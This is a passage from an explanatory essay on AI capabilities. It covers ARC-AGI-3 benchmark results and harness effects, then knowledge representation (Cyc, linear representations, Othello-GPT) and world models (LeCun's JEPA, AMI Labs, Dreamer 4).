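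By then the puzzles had become a weaker test of learning. ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3, while reasoning about a puzzle, correctly named the colours that the grid's numbers stood for. Its instructions had not mentioned the benchmark or its colour code, so it had probably seen many ARC puzzles in training. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the solutions that a program confirms. The model is then very familiar with the type of puzzle, even though each test puzzle is new to it. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with both benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it.

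### Playing a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize announced on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with turn-based games. The screen is a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The games contain no text, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games.

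A model that starts ls20, one of the public games, receives 4,096 colour codes and a list of the actions it can take. This input doesn't specify which cells form an object, which object the model controls, or that it has three lives. Pressing keys at random wins the first level about once in 355 tries. The designers usually limit random play to one success in 10,000 tries, but they make an exception for the first level because it is deliberately easy, to show players what the game is about.

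In a simpler, imaginary game with the same format, the player presses a key to see what happens, and a red square moves left. It tries the other keys and finds that grey cells stop the square and a striped cell turns it blue. This is exploration, and the rules the player infers from it are its model of the game. In one corner is a blue outline the size of the square. The player guesses that the aim is to put a blue square inside the outline, a step that ARC Prize calls goal-setting. It then plans a route over the stripes and into the corner. If the level number goes up, the guess was right. The next level might have a yellow outline and a new kind of cell, so the player would have to remember the old rules and discover another.

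Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test companies' models and keeps another 55 fully private for its annual contest. The private games are harder and are designed to use different rules from the public ones. To check that two games differed enough, the designers considered whether a single program could solve both. If that program was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions, they treated the games as too similar.

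### The score and the human baseline

The score depends on how many actions a player needs in a game it has never seen, because a player who understands the game quickly wastes few moves. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for the level is

S = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 1, so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the average. An unfinished level scores 0. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves.

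Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. A model that finishes only the first three levels, taking twice the baseline number of actions on each, scores 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 10%. The overall score is the average across games.

Because of the squaring and weighting, a model that finished the first level of every five-level game, taking five times as many actions as the baseline, would score only 0.27%. A model can therefore score below 1% and still have understood something about the games.

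The baseline comes from ten members of the public per game, who played at a testing centre in San Francisco. For each level, ARC Prize ranked the people who finished it by their number of actions and used the count of someone slightly better than average or in the middle, such as the third of five. It kept only games that at least two of the ten people completed. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, and the typical person would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

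### The scores of 2026

| Reported | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Original official | Semi-private | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Original official | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Original official | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with reasoning kept | Public | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
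| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Standard | Semi-private | 49.8% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | Semi-private | 81.2% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 70.3% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 100% |

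At launch, ARC Prize gave the models no tools and only a short instruction to win. Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.4% and GPT-5.4 with 0.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. This was a large improvement, but it seemed surprisingly low for a model that had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and finished the game Pokémon FireRed.

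OpenAI examined Sol's games and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings from its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced about a sixth as much text. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

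OpenAI measured this score itself and had an obvious interest in a higher one. But Chollet largely accepted its approach in principle. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects to harnesses built for the benchmark but considers general settings fair if every customer can use them.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's scores with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, and it used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also described how Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation.

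The annual contest's results came out on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56% and that its $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. On ARC-AGI-2, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Contest entries must run offline on limited hardware, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those of the large commercial models.

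### What changed when models kept their reasoning

The best comparison uses the same model at the same reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model may think before it answers. ARC Prize published these scores and costs for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
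| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The weights were the same in both columns, so the whole difference, 36 points at maximum effort and 60 at medium, must come from the harness. Much of what looked like an inability to learn was a lack of memory between moves. Extra effort helped a lot with the Standard harness and hardly at all with the Provider Adapter, probably because a model without its earlier reasoning has to redo it each turn, and does so better with more effort. People in the human tests could remember their earlier thinking, so the Provider Adapter gives a fairer comparison.

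Memory does not explain all of the improvement, though. When Sol kept its reasoning in OpenAI's experiment, it still scored only 38.3% on the easier public games. Astra scored higher on the harder games even with the Standard harness, so the models themselves must have improved too. Still, Sol's 38.3% is much closer than its official scores to the 48% scored by OpenAI's average tester.

The Standard harness also rewards writing notes that will be useful later, a skill that matters outside games. Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with this harness, compared with 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable may write better notes, or Astra may depend more on private reasoning that the notes leave out, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

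Scores from harnesses designed for the benchmark are harder to interpret. A team at Duke University built one that let a model search its own history of moves with short programs. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without it. The researchers had developed the harness on three public games, and ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses don't reliably help on unfamiliar ones. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened in the game. They reached about 99% by running one Claude model, then running a second on any game where the first scored below 80 and keeping the better result. This shows that models from July could play the public games very well with the right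 help, though people supplied some of the intelligence in that help.

In all these cases, the memory helps within a single game. None of the harnesses changes the model's weights, so a high score doesn't show that a model would be better at its hundredth game than at its first.

### A contest entry with no single key component

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system for both tracks of the contest, built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model whose weights anyone can download. In the games, each agent tests a guess about the rules with a short series of actions, then writes the result to a file. The files contain confirmed rules, rejected guesses, and small reusable programs, and they remain available after the context window has filled up. For the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, several agents separately write programs that turn the first grid of each pair into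 the second. Another agent inspects the programs and revises the answers.

Much of the work went into making this run on the contest's hardware. The model has 176 billion weights, and for the games it had to share one graphics card with several agents. Frieder removed parts of the network, stored many of the remaining weights in only three bits each, and trained a smaller model to draft text that the large one could check quickly. One of the two final submissions in each track also used weights improved by reinforcement learning, though the system did no training on the test games.

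The best submissions scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Both figures come from the contest's public leaderboard, which ranks entries during the contest and is separate from the final private ranking. Frieder concludes that the scores depend on many choices about how to design, train and run the model, and that no single component accounts for them.

OpenAI could triple a score with two settings because it had trained Sol to rely on its earlier reasoning, which the official harness removed. Restoring that reasoning made a large difference at once. Frieder, by contrast, had to build a whole system around a downloadable model, and each weak part could hold back the rest. His conclusion is about how to build a strong entry, so models may still lack one particular capability. But it suggests that supplying even an obvious missing capability, such as memory between moves, may take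 a lot of ordinary engineering.

### A closed gap or an easy setting

The designers took launch scores below 1% as a sign of how far AI was from human adaptability, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argued that language models were still limited to the kinds of task they had trained on, and that highly efficient adaptation was far out of reach. Within six months, a general-purpose model matched the human baseline on private games that ARC Prize had designed to be unlike the public ones. The result depended on settings that were not designed for the benchmark. Anyone who had named exploration or goal inference as the missing capability in March would have had to reconsider by September.

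However, the games suit AI. Each has only a few actions, the effect of every action is visible immediately, and wrong moves do no lasting harm. Like Atari games, they meet all three conditions for rapid progress, because developers can write similar games for a model to practise on. ARC Prize warned in March that training on imitations of its games could raise scores without making models more generally capable. Outsiders don't know how much of this training Astra had.

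That practice matters under Chollet's own definition. The benchmark counts a model's actions in the new game but not its earlier practice. If Astra had already played a million similar games, it could match a person's score and still be a much less efficient learner. The people tested in San Francisco had presumably played video games before too, but far fewer than a million. Astra's best run also cost about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $20 for each game they completed.

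Results on real work support the more cautious interpretation. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the games with the Provider Adapter, but it and other models fell short of an employee's standard when Epoch AI tested them on its own routine work. So current models can learn the rules of a small unfamiliar world about as efficiently as people, as long as they can remember what they have tried. The games provide little evidence about whether models can do the same in a job where feedback takes weeks.

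### Finding a goal and choosing one

ARC Prize says its games reward "the ability to set your own goals when the objective isn't clear". This description conflates goal inference with goal formation. The games require goal inference, which means discovering a goal that already exists. The designers decided in advance what wins each level, and the instructions tell the model to win. A guess about the goal is either right or wrong, and moving on to the next level confirms a right one. Goal formation means choosing what to aim for when nobody has fixed the answer, as the designers did when they invented the games. ARC Prize's next benchmark, planned for early 2027, is supposed to test something closer to goal formation.

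Subgoals are a partial exception. In the imaginary game with the striped cell, the player decides for itself to use five moves to find out what the stripes do, because the answer might help it win. Astra must have chosen many such subgoals to reach 99.9%, so current models can form this limited kind of goal.

Goal inference is also harder outside games. A manager who asks for a short report on a supplier may really want to know whether to cancel the contract. The employee gets no signal like a rising level number for working this out, and may not learn of a wrong guess until the contract has been renewed.

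## Knowledge representation: written rules and learned concepts

A player who works out the rules of an unfamiliar game has to keep them in some form, most obviously a written list. For decades, many AI researchers expected machines to hold all their knowledge this way, as explicit statements that a program combines by logic. This approach is called symbolic AI. A neural network instead stores what it has learned in its weights, which nobody wrote and which are very hard to interpret. If general intelligence needs a better way to represent knowledge, people may have to build one in, or networks may learn one themselves.

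### Cyc

Douglas Lenat began the largest symbolic project, Cyc, in 1984. He wanted it to contain the common sense that writers leave out because readers already have it. Lenat (1995) described a circular problem: a program can't understand a text without knowing about the world, and can't learn about the world by reading until it understands texts. His solution was to write roughly a million statements by hand, after which Cyc would learn for itself.

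Cyc's staff studied ordinary sentences to find the missing knowledge. When people read that somebody led a horse into a barn while "its head" was still wet, they know the head is the horse's because barns don't have heads. According to *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), the staff then generalized each fact as far as they could, for example to "animals have heads", and wrote it in a logical language. Listing which of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing are different from each other would take about a hundred million statements, so the staff instead gave Cyc the biological classification of species and a single rule that two groups have no members in common unless one lies inside the other.

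Cyc could then answer questions that no statement covered directly, such as whether a woman watching her daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc has rules that people love their children, that a first step is an accomplishment, that people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something, and that happy people smile. To answer the question, Cyc adds the assumption that the woman is not smiling, derives a contradiction from the rules, and concludes that she is. It can also print every step to explain its answer, which is still hard to get from a neural network.

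### A bird that cannot fly

Each of those rules is only usually true, and ordinary logic has no way to express "usually". Suppose a program contains the statements that every bird flies, every penguin is a bird, and Tweety is a penguin. It follows that Tweety flies. Adding that no penguin flies doesn't remove this conclusion, because in ordinary logic new information never cancels an old conclusion. The program now contains a contradiction, from which it can derive any statement. The first rule could be changed to "every bird except a penguin flies", but there are also ostriches, chicks and birds with broken wings. The program would have to rule out every exception before concluding that a sparrow flies.

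The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes logics that allow a program to withdraw conclusions. The first rule becomes "birds usually fly", and when two such rules conflict, the more specific one overrides the other. Penguins are a kind of bird, so the program follows the rule about penguins and concludes that Tweety doesn't fly. Whether she has wings is less clear, because birds usually do but Tweety is already an unusual bird. One proposal is to withhold only the properties causally connected with flying, such as strong forelimb muscles. But penguins do have strong forelimb muscles, because they swim with their wings. The program can get this right only if someone has written down that fact about swimming.

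Cyc used rules of this kind, including exceptions to exceptions. For example, teachers usually sit a lot at work, gym teachers don't, and an injured gym teacher does. The method could handle exceptions, but they greatly increased the amount people had to write.

The number of statements also made reasoning slow. Cyc's general reasoning program ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, so the staff switched it off. They relied instead on over 1,100 specialised programs, also written by hand, such as one for balancing chemical equations. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the project's total at about 30 million statements, $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. That is thirty times as many statements as Lenat had planned for, but Cyc never began to learn by itself, as he had predicted it would.

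Cyc was a closed system, so outsiders had little chance to test or improve it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests this as one reason for its lukewarm reception. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues still want a general store of knowledge like the one Lenat set out to build (*A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, 2025). But language models have learned much of this common sense from text, without anyone writing it out as rules.

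### Concepts as directions

When a neural network processes a word, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. A list of two numbers is a point on a plane, and a list of thousands is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept is a direction in this space, and the further an activation lies in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses furriness as an example.

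Imagine a layer with only two numbers, in which furriness is the direction f = (0.6, 0.8) and size is the direction s = (−0.8, 0.6). The two directions are at right angles and have length 1. A cat with 5 units of furriness and 1 unit of size has the activation

5f + 1s = (3 − 0.8, 4 + 0.6) = (2.2, 4.6).

Furriness depends on both numbers in the activation. We measure it by multiplying each number by the corresponding number in f and adding the results: 2.2 × 0.6 + 4.6 × 0.8 = 5. The same calculation with s gives 1. Subtracting 5f from the activation makes the cat hairless and leaves only its size. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) describes both operations for real language models, where changing an activation this way can change the model's behaviour.

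Such a system needs no special rule for penguins. Its activation for a penguin can lie far along the direction for birds but barely along the direction for flight. Training sets both amounts from examples, as it does for a sparrow.

A plane has room for only two directions at right angles. If a third concept had the direction (1, 0), 5 units of it would register as 3 units of furriness. Language models have to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual explanation that they use overlapping directions. With many dimensions, the overlap can be tiny. In 10,000 dimensions, 5 units of one randomly chosen direction would typically register as about 0.05 units of another.

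*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence. Researchers have found directions for sentiment, truthfulness and the latitude and longitude of places. In 2024, researchers strengthened a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers shifted towards the bridge. But experiments from 2025 found that some concepts have other shapes, with the days of the week arranged in a circle and the numbers used in two-digit addition along a spiral. These results refute the claim that every concept is a straight direction, but they hardly show a weakness in the networks, since a circle represents a repeating week better than a line does.

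In another 2025 study, researchers found a direction for relations that are common in text, such as that between a country and its capital, but not for rarer ones, such as that between a company and its chief executive. So a network's knowledge may be well organised only where it has had many examples. Or the researchers' methods may have missed something, as happened earlier with a network trained on the board game Othello.

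### Othello-GPT

In Othello, a player who places a disc captures the opponent's discs in a line between it and another of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C4, with no board or rules included, and the network had to predict the next one.

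In new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. A version whose training games included only three of the four possible openings had an error rate of 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

The researchers then trained a probe, a second small network, to predict the board from Othello-GPT's activations. It got 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with about 26% when they applied the same method to an untrained network. But a probe can find information that the network never uses. To check this, the researchers changed the activations until the probe's prediction for one square changed, then had Othello-GPT continue from there. Its predicted moves now fitted the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the edit had had no effect. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce,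 so the network could not have learned them from examples.

The probe had to be nonlinear, because a linear probe, which looks for directions, got more than 20% of squares wrong. This seemed to count against the linear hypothesis until *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found the board in linear form. The network recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, while Li and colleagues had tested for whether it was black or white. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes were right 99% of the time about "mine" and "yours", compared with 62–75% about black and white. The network's concept is more convenient because the same rule for legal moves works for both players.

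In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello. All seven learned the layout of the board, with accuracy of up to 99%. This is good evidence that networks can learn a representation nobody built into them, at least for a small world with exact rules and millions of examples.

### Right answers from disordered knowledge

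A correct picture of the board doesn't mean the network arrives at it in a sensible way. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a network can give perfect answers while its knowledge is "fractured" and "entangled". Knowledge is fractured when the network has several separate mechanisms for what should be a single concept, and entangled when mechanisms for unrelated things interfere with each other. A program has a fault similar to fracture if somebody has copied the same calculation into ten places, because correcting one copy leaves the other nine wrong.

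Their experiment used networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's position and returning its colour. One of these networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked the pictures they found interesting and the software bred new variations from them. Nobody had set out to make a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout and random weights, and trained it in the usual way to copy the skull. The two pictures look the same.

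The networks are very different inside. In the one from Picbreeder, the left and right sides of the skull share the same machinery from an early layer onwards. The trained network shows no such symmetry until its final layer. When the researchers varied individual weights in the Picbreeder network, one changed how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. Changing a weight in the trained network produced only meaningless distortions.

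The evidence from language models is more indirect. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers, but failed at the same sum with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 can do both, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it may have learned a single counting procedure or just more separate ones. They also cite studies of networks' inner workings. Othello-GPT tracks the board using many narrow rules, including one that applies only if a player has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. Claude added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule of thumb for numbers of about that size.

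The skull result may not carry over to language models, though. The trained network had only one picture to copy, and its training didn't reward the ability to draw others. A network that has to predict trillions of words can't have a separate mechanism for every case. Kumar and colleagues accept that more examples might lead a network to unify its knowledge, and suggest testing this by training on many skulls. The Picbreeder network also had an unusual history, since visitors had selected symmetrical pictures long before the skull appeared. The trained network's disorder doesn't seem to be just a result of examining it neuron by neuron, which could have been the wrong approach, much as black and white were the wrong categories for Othello. When the researchers also varied the weights in random combinations, the trained network's picture still lost its structure, while the Picbreeder network's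 changed in meaningful ways.

If disorder were a serious obstacle in large models, it should do the most harm at the edge of human knowledge, where examples are scarce. The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with a strong version of that prediction. They don't rule out that disorder makes discovery require more computation, since OpenAI used thousands of agents on a single problem.

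### Marcus's case for hybrids

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic systems. In their joint paper, Lenat and Marcus complain that language models produce plausible text that may not be correct. For example, ChatGPT wrote that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Lenat and Marcus propose using Cyc to check a model's claims and generate common-sense statements to train it on, and using the model to translate English into Cyc's logical language. GPT-3's first attempt at translation was poor. It translated a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date as if the date had touched the object.

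They also describe a medical project in which the combination worked. Statistics had linked mutations in patients' DNA to diseases, but many of the links were coincidental. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link, for example from a mutation to a protein and on to the loss of bone. The intermediate steps predicted other symptoms, which researchers could look for in the patients' records.

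Knoop and Chollet (2024) similarly argued in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning was not enough for the ARC puzzles and needed to be combined with a method for writing programs automatically. Two months later, OpenAI's language model o3 did well on those puzzles.

AlexNot, a 2026 program without any neural network, is a test of the symbolic half alone. It tries to solve an ARC puzzle by finding a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid, as Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It varies the more promising programs and keeps the best, as in evolution, using pattern detectors to guide the search. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 at $0.000035 per puzzle. ARC Prize lists 12.6% for the third-place entry in its 2025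 contest, at $0.20 per puzzle, though on a different, private set.

Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that had won that contest with 24.0%. The combination scored 31.53% on the 2026 leaderboard. This supports Marcus, but the puzzles behind the two figures may not be equally hard, so the gain could be larger or smaller than 7.5 points. A better comparison would also test NVARC with a second neural system, since two different methods often do better together than either alone. The pattern detectors have the same problem as Cyc, because people decided in advance which basic concepts the program would need. Even so, 13.33% at such a low cost is impressive. Case and Danger don't want AI to become purely symbolic again.

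The strongest evidence for hybrids comes from mathematics, where Lean checks the proofs that language models write. Marcus was right that the combination would be powerful. But Lean's library covers only mathematics and has no facts about everyday things such as horses or barns. Exact checking is the part of Lenat's plan that has done well, while neural networks have supplied most of the everyday knowledge.

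### Rules in Astra's own shorthand

GPT-6 Astra went further in the ARC-AGI-3 games by supplying its own symbols. According to ARC Prize, its compact notation expressed each game's mechanics as logical rules, and Astra used it to track the game and plan moves. A separate symbolic system with built-in rules is less useful to a network that can write rules as needed.

However, Astra scored much lower when it had only its notes, so the notes must have left out something useful, perhaps more rules or knowledge that is hard to put into rules. ARC Prize also points out that the games are deterministic and closed. Their rules always hold, whereas almost every rule in a hospital or an office has exceptions.

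### Built in or learned

The evidence favours learned representations. Othello-GPT learned a concept of the board that suited the game better than the one its researchers first looked for, and Astra wrote down rules when a game required them. People still supply tools such as Lean, but they no longer need to write out what a model should know about the world. The most serious remaining doubt is whether networks organise their knowledge well when examples are scarce.

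Ordinary test scores can't show whether a model's knowledge is unified or fractured. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains that two representations can produce the same outputs but respond differently to an intervention. One could test for this by teaching a model a faster way to do arithmetic using only calculus problems, then giving it physics problems. The model should improve at physics too if it has one concept of arithmetic, but only at calculus if its knowledge is fractured.

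Researchers could test whether a representation has to be built in by training pairs of networks of several sizes on the same data, with hand-made concepts built into only one network in each pair. If the advantage of the networks with built-in concepts shrank as size increased, that would suggest that the larger networks without them were learning the concepts anyway, as may have happened with counting between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If the advantage stayed the same or grew, especially on problems unlike the training data, Marcus would have a much stronger case.

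## World models: predicting the effects of actions

A system can have well-organised concepts of cups and tables and still not know what will happen to a cup if it pushes too hard. To choose actions well, it has to predict their effects, using an internal model called a world model. According to Quanta Magazine, LeCun, Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio all consider world models essential for truly intelligent AI. LeCun also argues that language models will never acquire a good enough world model from text.

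### Trying out actions in advance

According to 蒋's (2026) Chinese-language survey of the field, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, AI researchers usually trace the idea of world models to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind carries a small-scale model of external reality and of its own possible actions. Such a model would let a person try out alternatives in thought and drop the dangerous ones.

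Suppose a robot has to push a cup to the 90 cm mark on a table 100 cm long. The cup stands at 60 cm, and the robot's model predicts that it will slide 2 cm for each unit of force. The robot considers forces of 10, 15 and 25 units and predicts that the cup would stop at 80 cm, stop at 90 cm or fall off the end. It chooses 15 without having to try any of the pushes on the real cup. But if the table is wet and the cup slides 3 cm per unit, the same push would take it to 105 cm, so it would fall off.

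Errors also accumulate over a long plan. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 37% chance of getting 100 steps in a row right. Robots therefore usually carry out the beginning of a plan, look at the result and plan again. MuZero also replanned in board games, searching through predicted moves before each turn.

### What counts as a world model

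LeCun's definition fits the cup example. He said on a podcast that a world model enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions" (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs generates three-dimensional scenes, calls the term one of the "most overloaded" in AI. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds that people apply the term to video generators and learned simulators, among other things.

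Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, also complains that "world model" has no agreed definition. She borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT that ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow. Only a simulator can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier. When she wrote the post, Mitchell knew of little evidence that language models contained anything like a simulator. She has since told an interviewer, whom 蒋 quotes, that she fears people will use the term as a label for whatever separates current AI from AGI. That would make the claim that world models are the missing capability untestable, so LeCun's narrower meaning is worth keeping.

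### LeCun's case against text

LeCun often compares a large language model with a four-year-old. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total. The model trains on about the same amount of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read, but it can't clear a table as the child can. LeCun concludes that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, because nobody needs to write it down. He and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote, in a passage Mitchell quotes, that a system trained only on language would always fall well short of human intelligence, however long it trained.

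The comparison of bytes is weaker than it looks, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical and the child's 10¹⁴ bytes therefore contain much less information than the same amount of text. Children born blind also learn to reason and to find their way around, though touch and hearing supply far fewer bytes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, takes the opposite view of text, which he calls "a projection of the world". He argues that a network has to learn about that world to predict the text. The leading models now learn from pictures as well, so the argument about language alone no longer applies to them directly, though LeCun would still object to how they learn.

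### Predicting encodings instead of pixels

His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA model might be trained on a video of a ball rolling past a tree, with the second half hidden. A network called an encoder turns the visible half into a list of numbers, its encoding. A second encoder does the same for the hidden half. A third network, the predictor, predicts the second list from the first alone. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the distance between the predicted list and the real one.

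In a simple case, the encoding might consist of the ball's position and speed. If the visible half gives (3, 2), the predictor might produce (5, 2). If the hidden half gives (5.1, 2), the squared error is 0.1², or 0.01. A network that had to predict pixels would also have to predict the exact position of every leaf on the tree. The leaves move unpredictably, so they would cause most of its error however well it predicted the ball's motion. An encoder can leave the leaves out of the encoding. Real encodings have hundreds of numbers or more, and training determines what they stand for.

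This freedom lets an encoder produce (0, 0) for every scene, which would make prediction perfect but the encodings useless. Developers prevent this by, for example, penalising encodings that vary too little from one scene to another.

So far the predictor has learned only what tends to happen next. To make it useful for planning, developers also give it the robot's action as an input. The robot then encodes a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a shelf. It uses the predictor to estimate the result of several possible actions and performs the one whose predicted encoding is closest to the goal's.

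Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025 while LeCun was there, worked this way. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It then guided robot arms in picking up and moving unfamiliar objects, with reported success rates of 65–80%. Most of the learning came from watching, as LeCun had hoped, though moving one object across a table is a short task. Randall Balestriero, who has worked with LeCun on JEPA, reportedly said the biggest unknown is how to tell whether an encoding has kept the information that planning will need. An encoder that omits unimportant details, such as leaves, could also omit a thin wire that matters to the task.

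### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris. He still considers large language models a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). IBM puts AMI Labs' first funding at $1.03 billion. In September 2026, Michael Rabbat, the company's vice president for world models, said that it was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

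The public evidence consists of research papers. One model, LeWorldModel, makes much larger prediction errors when an object in a scene suddenly teleports, so it has learned something about how objects normally move without being taught it. French Tech Journal reports that LeWorldModel matched or beat systems with ready-made encoders on simpler control tasks but did worse than them in complex 3D scenes.

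A paper from October 2026 addresses long plans by stacking several JEPAs, each of which predicts further ahead than the one below and passes subgoals down to it. The top level might plan to reach the far corridor of a maze, while the bottom level plans how to move a robot's legs. With three levels, success at Visual AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze, rose from 18% to 73%, according to French Tech Journal (2026). This is a large gain on long plans, where accumulating errors would be expected to cause failures, but a maze has few kinds of object and its walls don't move.

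Researchers linked to AMI also improved a robot arm's success rate that month. FutureSearch points out that they used their own laboratory's benchmark and did not compare their planner with the leading language models. None of this comes close to testing LeCun's main claim, which is about what the two approaches can do at their best. So far, AMI has had only about a year and a small fraction of the money that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent.

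### Dreamer 4: practice in an imagined game

Besides using a world model to plan each move, an agent can practise inside it. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind system that learned to play the video game Minecraft this way. Its hardest task was to mine a diamond. The player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world and has to collect wood, make a series of better tools and dig deep underground. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

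Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing. First, it learned to compress each video frame into a set of numbers and to predict the next set from the player's action. Next, it learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would complete a task. Finally, it practised by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions, and did not play the real game until the test. The world model predicted the result of each action, and the system's own estimate of success supplied the reward.

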